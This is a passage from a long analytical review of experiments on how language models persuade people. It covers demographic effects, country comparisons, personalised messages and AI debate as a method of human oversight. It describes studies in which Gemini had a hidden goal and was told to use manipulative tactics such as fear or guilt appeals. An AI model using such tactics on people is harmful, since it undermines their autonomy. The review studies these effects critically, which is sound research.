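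People without a bachelor's degree also rated the climate chat lower than graduates, and their attitudes moved 0.07 points further (p = 0.002). Schooling made no significant difference to attitude change on Black Lives Matter. Men and women rated the chats about equally, as did white and non-white participants, but these ratings measure only how much they liked the conversation.

The audit had no control group, because everyone talked to GPT-3 about the topic on which they rated their attitudes, so regression to the mean could explain the result for the opinion minority. The attitude questions had an internal consistency of 0.86 to 0.88, so about 13% of the variation in scores was noise. In a bell-shaped distribution, the lowest quarter averages 1.7 standard deviations below the rest, and 13% of that gap should close on a second measurement even if nobody changes their mind. If attitudes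 had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the gap would shrink by 0.2 points, as much as the entire climate result. The effect could be smaller, since people who remember their first answers tend to repeat them.

A ceiling effect could also explain the difference between graduates and non-graduates, if graduates started closer to the top of the scale.

GPT-3 also responded to the groups differently. On climate change, it gave people without a degree longer replies and more scientific justification, and it gave sceptics more links to outside sources. On Black Lives Matter, it was more likely to state a preference without giving reasons in replies to either group. People without a degree may have changed their views on climate change more simply because they got more evidence.

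The sample also limits what the audit can show about schooling. About 82% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, which left fewer than 600 people without one across both topics. The researchers also excluded 22% of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks or staying off topic throughout the chat. Excluding people for what they did during the chat could have removed more unpersuaded people from one group than from another.

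### What a very large sample can rule out

Later experiments support one part of the audit's result: people who start out opposed move further. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports three experiments from December 2024 to May 2025 in which British adults discussed political issues with 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Compared with a control group, the models moved attitudes by 9.4 points out of 100 on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. Regression to the mean can't explain the larger effect if those people were compared with controls who also initially disagreed, but they did have more room to move.

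Differences in starting position make demographic comparisons harder to interpret. Suppose half of all participants initially disagree with the model and move by 15.2 points, while the other half move by 3.6, which gives the average of 9.4. If 60% of older people disagree but only 40% of younger people do, the older group will move about 2.3 points further, even though older and younger people with the same starting position respond identically. Hackenburg and colleagues reduced this problem by using a politically balanced set of 707 positions, so that a conservative group would not always be on the opposing side.

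The experiments had 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals. A sample of 76,977 separate people would give 80% power to detect a 1.3-point difference in persuasion between two equal halves, such as men and women, assuming a residual standard deviation of 20 points and a tenth of the sample in the control group. Repeat participation would make the test somewhat less precise, but it could still detect differences that almost every other experiment in this field would miss.

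The main article doesn't report separate effects for men and women, age groups or levels of schooling, but it does test indirectly whether these traits matter. Online panels differ from the general population, so Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their key analyses to match the United Kingdom's population on age, sex and education, giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. The results were substantively identical.

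If some groups were much easier to persuade than others, reweighting should have changed the average effect. For example, if people over 55 made up 15% of the sample but 40% of the population, an 8-point gap in persuasion between older and younger people would change the average by 2 points, which would be easy to notice. A 2-point gap would change it by only half a point.

Reweighting is an even weaker test for sex, because most samples are already fairly balanced. If 60% of participants were women, compared with 51% of the population, a 5-point gap between men and women would change the reweighted average by less than half a point. The reweighting is therefore reasonable evidence against large differences by age or schooling, but small ones remain possible. It provides little evidence about sex and none about race, which was not among the weights.

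Small differences between demographic groups would fit earlier research on persuasion by humans. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which new information moved people's political attitudes in the same direction, largely regardless of demographics. This pattern, known as parallel persuasion, is only indirect evidence about conversations with a model.

### Age in the conspiracy dialogues

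Age looked more important in the GPT-4 Turbo experiments of 2024, where it ranked high in both causal forests. But the ranking doesn't show the direction or size of the effect, and neither age nor education consistently moderated the effect in the ordinary regressions. Those regressions could still have missed a difference that matters. If 60% of the roughly 2,100 people in the corrected samples had the debunking dialogue and the residual standard deviation was 20 points, the treatment effect would have to change by about 2.5 points per standard deviation of age for an 80% chance of detecting it, even with both experiments combined. If that standard deviation was 15 years, a gap of less than 5 points between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds could easily have gone unnoticed.

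Later experiments have not confirmed that age matters. Aldahoul and colleagues, for example, did not include it among the six moderators they preregistered for their 2026 policy chats. Age could plausibly have an effect in either direction, because younger people may trust chatbots more, while older people may know less about how a chatbot can mislead them. A new experiment should therefore predict a direction in advance and allow for a curved relationship between age and persuasion. For now, the forest's ranking is a reason to study age, but not evidence that the young or the old are easier to persuade.

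### Britain, the United States and India

Most of the large experiments took place in Britain or the United States, so it is uncertain how well their results apply elsewhere. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared Britain and the United States with India in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their study had 10,101 participants: 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

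Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. A third of them read information cards that favoured one option. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds, and the model had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For half of these people, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

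The table covers people who initially disagreed with the cards or the model. It shows how many changed sides across the three countries combined, with shares calculated from the published results.

| Subject | Read the cards | Talked to Gemini, which had only a goal | Talked to Gemini, which was also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
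| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues compared countries on how many people changed sides, how many became firmer in their original view, and how many took two kinds of action. The actions varied by subject and included signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, and giving up part of a bonus to support a cause or try a supplement.

Results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the published table of results, British and American participants differed in five of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take both kinds of action on public policy and health, even though fewer of them became firmer in their views. On public policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to become firmer in their views and to donate.

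Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation results from one region may not apply to another. That is a sensible default, but their comparisons between countries don't show that Gemini was more persuasive in one country than in another. They appear to combine all three conditions, including the one in which people only read cards. Suppose 30% of Americans change sides after reading the cards and 45% do after talking to Gemini, and in India 40% and 55% do. The model adds 15 percentage points in both countries. With two-thirds of participants talking to the model, the combined shares are 40% and 50%, which looks like a national difference in susceptibility to the model.

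To find out whether persuasion differed by country, the researchers would have to test the interaction between country and condition. On public policy, about 530 people per country started on the opposite side. With samples that small, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two countries only if the model's odds ratio in one were about 2.2 times that in the other. It could probably distinguish an odds ratio of 3 from one of 1.4, but not from one of 2.

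Even a significant interaction with country might come from the policies discussed rather than the people. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid and police facial recognition. Britain and the United States shared only one policy, facial recognition, and India shared none with either.

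The financial stakes also differed. British and American participants read that they could lose half of an extra £1 or $1 if they invested it, while Indian participants read that they could lose part or all of ₹60. Someone might be more likely to refuse the second offer without being any harder to persuade.

The health experiment seems to have used the same supplements in every country, so it allows the fairest comparison. In that experiment, India differed from the other two countries on all four outcomes, while Britain and the United States differed from each other only in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial. So the policies can't explain every difference between India and the other two countries. Indian participants may have taken more action after smaller changes in belief because they were generally more willing to agree to requests, but that would also have raised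 the number who acted among people who read the cards.

Starting attitudes also affect these outcomes. More people will change sides in a country where many start near the midpoint than in a country with firm views, even if everyone moves equally far. The measure of firmer belief has a similar problem, because it required people to move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. That is 20 points for someone who starts at 60 but only 5 for someone who starts at 90.

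Crowd workers may represent some countries better than others. If internet access and schooling are less evenly spread in India than in Britain, Indian crowd workers will differ more from their fellow citizens than British ones do. A comparison of the two groups would then partly reflect who signs up for paid surveys in each country. Researchers could reduce this problem by matching participants on age, schooling and starting attitude, but they couldn't match them on traits they didn't measure.

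### People the online samples leave out

Weighting can help when a sample underrepresents a group, but not when it leaves the group out. If an online panel has few people over 75, an analyst can count each of them several times. But those few then stand in for everyone their age, including people who have dementia or have never used a chatbot. If the missing people respond differently from those who signed up, weighting won't reveal the difference.

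For their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only adults who spoke fluent English, had an account on the survey platform Prolific and passed a short writing test. These rules help to produce usable conversations, but they exclude children and many people who have difficulty reading or writing. People in an acute mental health crisis are also unlikely to be filling in surveys for money, and if a few did take part, the average would not show how they responded.

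These experiments therefore can't test several common claims about vulnerable groups. A model might persuade children more easily than adults, or have more influence over people with dementia, people in a psychotic episode or lonely people who talk to a companion chatbot every night. These claims are plausible, and a null result for age among healthy adults who take surveys is no evidence against them. If 60-year-olds in a survey panel were persuaded more on average, that would not be good evidence that people with dementia are at risk either.

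The gap matters for regulation because Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of such exploitation to future research, and say that mental health, companionship and romance also need study. They also point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to measure it.

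Harmless experiments could still fill part of the gap. With parents' consent, researchers could test whether a model changes teenagers' choice between two equally good charities. They could recruit older people by telephone or through community centres, lend them tablets, and include a control chat for comparison. Even a harmless persuasion experiment may be hard to justify for people in crisis, so the evidence about them will have to come mostly from clinical records and chat logs. Researchers can use those to see what happened to someone who talked to a chatbot, but not what would have happened without it.

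## Is a model more persuasive when it knows who it is talking to?

A campaign that knows a voter's age, party or personality can use that information to decide whom to talk to or what to say to each person. The second use is personalisation, which political scientists often call microtargeting. It means giving a model information about a person so that it can fit its arguments to them. Personalisation requires a trait that predicts which argument will persuade a person most. Such traits may be rarer than the ones needed to decide whom to talk to, which predict who will be persuaded most.

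### When tailoring can pay

Suppose a city wants residents to support a new tram line and has two messages, one about jobs and one about air pollution. Half of the residents are under 45. The table shows by how many points each message would change support in each age group.

| Message | Under 45 | 45 and over | Average if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Air pollution | 6 | 4 | 5 |

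If the city sends either message to everyone, support rises by 5 points on average. If it sends each group the message that suits it, support rises by 6, so matching adds 1 point.

That gain assumes the city always knows which message works better for each person. If a model picks the better message for 75% of people, the gain is only half a point, and if it picks correctly for 50%, there is no gain.

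Now suppose the jobs message moves younger people by 6 points and older people by 10, while the pollution message moves them by 4 and 5 points, respectively. Age is a strong moderator here, and a city with little money should talk to older people. But the jobs message is better for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing. It also gains nothing if persuasion is fully parallel, because each message then works equally well on both groups.

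Unlike ordinary moderator tests, personalisation experiments can therefore detect whether people who are equally easy to persuade overall respond best to different arguments.

Gains this small are hard to detect. With a residual standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 12,500 people for 80% power to detect a 1-point advantage of matched messages over a generic one. Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones requires only about 3,100 people, because the difference is 2 points (6 against 4). But this difference overstates what a campaign would gain from matching, since no campaign would deliberately send people mismatched messages.

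### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 American adults debated either GPT-4 or another participant on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random. They gave some opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more persuasive.

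Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares their odds of ending closer to the opponent's side in each condition with the odds after debating a human who had no personal information about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −16% (−42% to +23%) |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +22% (−16% to +77%) |
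| GPT-4 with personal information | +81% (+26% to +161%) |

The 81% combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of having the information. The information alone raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (p = 0.04). Only 150 people debated each version, and the interval implied by that p-value runs from about 2% to 117%, so the data fit anything from a negligible gain to a very large one.

Salvi and colleagues also divided the 30 propositions into three sets by how strongly a separate sample of 60 Americans felt about them. GPT-4 with personal information clearly outperformed human opponents on propositions that people felt weakly or moderately about. On those they felt strongly about, the estimate of +64% was not significant (−15% to +216%, p = 0.14).

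This is weak evidence that strong opinions protect people against tailored arguments. The estimate is only slightly lower than the overall one, and its interval is wide because each set contained a third of the debates. In the originally planned analysis, the advantage was significant in all three sets. The sets also group topics rather than people, and someone may care a great deal about a question most Americans find dull.

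GPT-4's writing style barely changed when it had personal information about participants. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues instead, as in the tram example. However, the debate format may have affected the result. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. People often persuade themselves of a position by arguing for it, so an advantage in debates may not carry over to conversations in which nobody has to argue.

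### Messages matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, that fitted messages to personality instead of demographics. In the first, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. Participants said which they found more persuasive, and extraverts tended to choose the one written for extraverts.

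Across all seven studies, 30 of 33 matching effects were in the expected direction and 20 were significant, far more than chance would produce. Matching worked most reliably for extraversion and openness to experience and not at all for agreeableness.

Most of these tests compared a matched message with a mismatched one, and a preference for one advertisement over another doesn't show that either changed anyone's mind. The last study came closer to the comparison that matters to a campaign, between a personalised message and a generic one. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and had ChatGPT write each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome, tailored to their most extreme trait. People who saw this version first were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one (p = 0.037). For Nike trainers, the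 difference was $5 and not significant (p = 0.15).

The researchers had planned to give ChatGPT each person's whole personality profile, but they dropped the plan because it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for the whole person.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) applied the idea to political advertisements. GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote British political advertisements from Facebook for people high or low in openness. About 800 people per model rated how persuasive they found ten of the advertisements. Ratings fell slightly as the mismatch in openness between reader and advertisement grew. The effect was statistically significant for ChatGPT (p < 0.001) but not quite for GPT-3 (p = 0.057).

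The effect for ChatGPT was less than half that for the original, human-written advertisements. It may be even smaller in typical use, because the researchers chose the ten pairs whose two versions differed most in openness.

Simchon and colleagues calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they count anyone who rates the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, whether or not that person's opinion changes. To defend this measure, they cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions.

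Later work gives reason to doubt that ratings are a good substitute for measuring opinion change. In a 2026 study by Eder and colleagues, in which people talked with GPT-5, ratings and opinion change showed opposite patterns, and matching the model's manner to people's extraversion had no significant effect on their opinions.

In a follow-up study, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings with political advertisements matched to their personality. The matched advertisements were still more persuasive than unmatched ones (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). This is consistent with Orchinik and Rand's finding that a warning halved attitude change, because a warning can make every message less persuasive and still leave a gap between matched and unmatched ones.

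### Generic messages that did as well or better

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) provides the clearest evidence against personalisation. In July 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues for a study of 8,587 Americans. Some people read a generic message. Others read one fitted to between one and nine of their own attributes, such as age, religion, occupation or party. A third group read one fitted to attributes they did not have, and a control group read nothing.

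| Issue | Generic message | Fitted to the reader | Fitted to false attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Attitude change is measured in points relative to the control group. The fitted messages did slightly worse on average than the generic ones, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The p-value implies an interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the experiment rules out a large average gain.

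On NATO, the generic message beat both the messages fitted to the reader and those fitted to false attributes. The messages fitted to the reader beat the falsely fitted ones by almost 5 points (p < 0.001), so if Hackenburg and Margetts had tested only those two versions, personalisation would have appeared to work very well. GPT-4 may have replaced a strong general argument for NATO with a weaker one that seemed to suit the reader.

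Giving GPT-4 more information did not help either. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points (p = 0.20), and no attribute was more useful than the others. The tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people. Hackenburg and Margetts found no such difference for several other traits, so the age result needs replication.

They suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. Alternatively, GPT-4 may not have known what different groups believe, or may have reduced them to stereotypes. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), which responds to their criticism of the article, stresses that the study tested one model and one way of prompting it, and that other experiments might well find a benefit.

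Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, soon found a similar result with GPT-4. In May 2024, 1,862 Americans took part in an experiment on immigration and 1,819 in another on what schools should teach. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message;
- a single message fitted to the person's traits and political views;
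- a six-turn conversation that argued directly;
- a six-turn conversation that used motivational interviewing, in which the model asks questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

The average effects were about 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message did about as well as the generic one, whatever people's initial opinion, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach. Argyle and colleagues say they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a 1-point gain like the one in the tram example.

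The fitted and generic messages used different wording, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments largely overlapped. The researchers wanted this, because it meant that no condition had better arguments than another. But it also meant that the experiment mostly tested whether a personal presentation makes the same argument more convincing, and hardly tested whether tailoring works by giving different people different arguments. Personal presentation did not make arguments more convincing in this experiment or in Yazan and colleagues' 2026 flood-barrier study, where GPT-5.4 was most persuasive without personal analogies.

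### What personalisation added among 76,977 participants

The British experiments of 2024 and 2025 by Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a very small gain. They tested three kinds of personalisation in conversations:

- In the first experiment, the model received the person's initial rating of the policy and their written explanation of it.
- In the second, the researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with information about the participant.
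- In the second and third, a reward model (here, a program trained to predict how persuasive a reply would be) chose among a dozen or more possible replies, either with or without information about the person.

The information for the last two methods included participants' initial rating and explanation, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their attitude, and the importance they gave the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues thus gave the model a good opportunity to use such traits to predict which argument would work.

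Personalisation raised the average effect by 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), from a base of 8.5. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The table compares this gain with the effects of other changes that the researchers tested or projected.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to open-source models | 2.3 |
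| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of basic instructions | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 1.6 |
| A reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference in their persuasiveness to post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. That difference was about eight times as large as the effect of personal information.

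Moral reframing is a form of tailoring in which the model connects a policy to the listener's own moral values. In testing, instructing a model to use it worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

In the tram example, a gain of 0.43 points would mean that the right message moves people only 0.86 points further than the wrong one if the model always picks correctly, or about 1.7 points further if it picks correctly 75% of the time. Either way, the arguments that work best on one kind of person seem to work nearly as well on others. That supports parallel persuasion, but only for differences that these models could predict. The reward model could choose only among replies with the same strategy, so it could not give facts to one person and a story to another.

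Information about a person can still help a campaign choose whom to talk to. In the same experiments, people who initially disagreed moved much further than average, so a campaign that wants to change as many minds as possible would gain far more from knowing who disagrees than from tailoring its arguments to each person.

### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that personality reveals more than demographics about which argument will work. The personality studies found gains and the two experiments with single political messages did not, but Salvi and colleagues found a gain with six basic demographic facts. The choice of outcome may also explain the difference, because the personality studies measured ratings of messages or willingness to pay instead of changes in opinion. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly giving a model demographic data,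 personality data or nothing, and measuring opinions in all three groups.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that personalisation might help more in dialogue than in a single message. This fits the GPT-4 debates but not the much larger British experiments, in which personalisation added less than half a point in conversation. In Poland, too, the gap between Lin and colleagues' two AIs was only 1.6 points smaller when the models had no personal information (p = 0.49). The implied interval runs from about 6 points smaller to 3 points larger, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

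Better models don't obviously explain the conflicting results either. The review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* contrasts early doubts about AI microtargeting with stronger recent evidence. But Matz's and Simchon's positive results came out months before Hackenburg and Margetts's null result, and the largest experiment, from 2025, found one of the smallest gains. A 2026 model might use a profile better than GPT-4 did, but testing that would require a large experiment comparing the model's personalized arguments with its generic ones.

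The comparison condition and the sample size explain more. Simchon and colleagues, and Matz and colleagues in most of their studies, compared matched messages with mismatched ones. In the tram example, this comparison doubles the apparent gain. Sample size matters most for the debates. If the true gain were 0.43 points on a 100-point scale with a residual standard deviation of 20, detecting it with 80% power would take about 68,000 people. An experiment with 300 people would have about a 5% chance of a significant result, hardly more than if personalisation did nothing, and any significant gain it found would greatly exaggerate the true one.

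Most of the political results are therefore consistent with a true gain of about half a point, which falls within Hackenburg and Margetts's interval and is too small for Argyle and colleagues to have detected.

The advantage in the debates may still be real and larger, because Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. Personal information can help a model choose which point to make when it has room for only one. This matters less when the model has several hundred words, because it can make all its points and let the listener respond to whichever is most convincing. If this is right, personal information should help most in short messages such as advertisements. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both the length limit and whether the model receives personal information.

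### A person's profile and a person's reasons

Fitting an argument to someone's profile is different from answering what they say. Suppose a man believes that the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave in the film. He needs an explanation of the flag, and a model could not tell that from his age, party or personality. Costello and colleagues personalised the dialogue in the second sense by giving GPT-4 Turbo the evidence each believer had offered.

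The comparison in the British experiments measured only the value of having personal information in advance. The model without that information could still ask for a person's reasons, or respond to them as they came up, during a conversation that lasted seven turns on average. The small gain from personal information therefore does not show that answering people's reasons is useless.

Comparing conversations with single messages gives some idea of how much a model's replies to a person might add to its persuasiveness. In the same experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message moved people 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Both of these differences are at least six times the gain from personalisation.

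But a conversation also contains more information than a single message. Across the instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Ten more claims could therefore account for most or all of the advantage of conversation, even if none of them responded to what the person had said. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation in their six-turn chats.

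A cleaner experiment would ask everyone for their reasons and then hold the amount of information constant. Half would read replies to their own reasons, and half would read replies the model had written for someone else with the same belief. If the first group changed their belief more, answering people's own reasons would be the cause.

The distinction matters for laws that restrict political targeting. If the British estimate is right, withholding personal data from a chatbot would reduce its effect only from about 8.9 points to 8.5. People could still tell the chatbot their reasons during the conversation.

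## When AI systems argue before a human judge, how much do the judge's prior beliefs matter?

In most of the experiments so far, a model argued for one side without an opponent. AI debate adds one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models with more expertise than their own. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer medical questions truthfully, but the people who grade its answers aren't doctors. In a debate, two copies of the model defend opposite answers and point out each other's mistakes, and a human judge picks the winner. The developer then trains the model to win. If judges usually pick the true side, this training rewards honest arguments.

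The judge of a debate between AI systems doesn't need to know the answer, but the method only works if true arguments have an advantage. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The method also assumes that a true argument moves judges more than the opposing false one, whatever they believed beforehand.

### When a judge's traits spoil the verdict

Suppose judges rate from 0 to 100 how likely the true answer is to be right, starting at 50, and pick that answer if their final rating is above 50.

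| Judge | Rise from the true argument | Fall from the false argument | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 20 | 12 | 58 |
| Anna | 10 | 6 | 54 |
| Ben | 8 | 12 | 46 |

Arguments for either side persuade Anna half as much as they persuade the typical judge, so she still picks the true answer. Ben discounts arguments for the true answer because it conflicts with something he believes, as theories of motivated reasoning predict. He picks the false answer, even though he is slightly easier to persuade than Anna on average. A moderator test that combined arguments for the true and false answers would show that both judges resist persuasion, but not that Ben discounts one side more than the other.

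Anna's resistance is harmless only if she starts near the middle. If she and the typical judge both started at 45, the typical judge would end at 53 and Anna at 49. A resistant judge who starts on the wrong side may therefore stay there.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge. The researchers assign the answer it argues for, which is right about half the time. There is no opposing model to offset the judge's general readiness to be persuaded. The typical judge would end at 70 after a true argument and at 38 after a false one, so they would always follow the adviser and be right only about half the time.

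The early experiments mostly compared these formats rather than the judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that non-expert judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models of different strengths. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result, according to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Later work has examined the judges' beliefs directly.

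### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges: 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. They answered once before and once after reading three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions. Each format had 448 sessions.

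| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics, while the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The abstract reports an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges (71.1 − 55.9) and 4.7 for sceptics (69.0 − 64.3). These figures are the differences in final accuracy between the two formats, so they don't show that debate itself helped sceptics less.

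The equal gains are encouraging for debate, but the estimates are imprecise. Even if every session were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two gains would extend about 9 points in either direction. Repeated sessions with the same judges probably make the interval wider.

The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before the debates, so their general views had hardly misled them about these claims. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how well debate works for judges like Ben, whose beliefs lead them to the wrong answer.

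The table shows how each group responded to true and false arguments in single-adviser sessions where the adviser argued against the judge's first answer.

| Adviser's argument | Mainstream judges who switched | Sceptical judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| True, to a judge who was wrong | 78% | 72% |
| False, to a judge who was right | 61% | 39% |

The difference between the groups was 16 points larger for false arguments than for true ones. Sceptics may therefore have resisted false arguments in particular, which would be a useful trait in a judge, but the standard error was about 13 points, so the extra 16 points could be due to chance.

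Rahman and colleagues tested whether the advantage of debate over a single adviser depended on judges' prior beliefs and found no significant interaction (odds ratio 1.55, 95% interval 0.87 to 2.74). Reliably detecting the observed difference of about 10 points would take around 2,600 independent sessions, almost three times as many as they had.

All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Some of debate's advantage over the single adviser may therefore come from better and more practised judges. Selecting for thoughtfulness may also have made mainstream and sceptical judges more alike.

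### Confident judges

Judges' confidence in their first answer may matter more than their general views. Rahman and colleagues grouped the sessions by this confidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected by debate | Right answers lost in debate | Wrong answers corrected by an adviser | Right answers lost to an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 62% | 12% | 54% | 41% |
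| Moderate (40–70) | 50% | 20% | 47% | 36% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33% | 13% | 42% | 27% |

With a single adviser, confident judges changed fewer of their answers, right or wrong, than unconfident judges did. In the debates, confident judges corrected far fewer wrong answers but were no better at keeping right ones. If this pattern is real, confidence is a harmful trait in a debate judge. However, the researchers compared the formats at each level of confidence and did not test whether confident and unconfident judges differed. The low-confidence figures also seem to come from only a few dozen answers.

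In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a weaker pattern in the same direction. They recruited 507 human judges across five formats. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about one of ten scientific or technological topics. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also accept a false claim about how the United States regulated them. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

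Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate (p = 0.028), but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Judges who were less confident at the start gained about 4 points more than the others, but the difference was not significant.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy on average, so if some judges were guessing, a group that began at 41% would tend to improve on a second attempt anyway. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher with debate than with an adviser, but with fewer than 100 judges in each group, a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.24).

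Another group read a debate and then answered a question on a related claim the debate had not covered. They were right 58% of the time, not significantly better than guessing, so there is little evidence that a debate corrected the false general belief in addition to the specific answer.

Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges and instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. Debate moved some of the models, but not all, further toward answers that fit the belief. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Instructing a model to hold a belief may not have the same effect as a belief that a person has formed.

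In another set of experiments, confidence protected people against false arguments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about physics, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. On the questions people were least sure about, GPT-4.5 was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. In people's first conversations, which were about answers they felt sure of, it changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for a right answer and 57% when it argued for a wrong one. This comparison was exploratory, and the difference was much smaller in the next experiment (65% for right answers and 59% for wrong ones).

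The kind of question may explain why confidence helped here but not in the COVID-19 debates. A person who is wrong about a probability puzzle can often follow a correct explanation and see the mistake. The judges of the COVID-19 claims couldn't look at the scientific sources, so a confident judge had no comparable way to discover an error. Researchers could test this by running debates on both kinds of question with the same judges.

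### Believing that the AI is usually right

A judge with no opinion about the question may still have a strong one about the model. Recchia and colleagues studied this by telling participants that an AI's answers were correct most of the time, but not always. The actual rate was 75%. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on their own knowledge.

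In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half also read model-written arguments for both answers before the discussion, much like a one-round debate. Overall, participants' final answers were 71% accurate, which was less accurate than the model's own answers.

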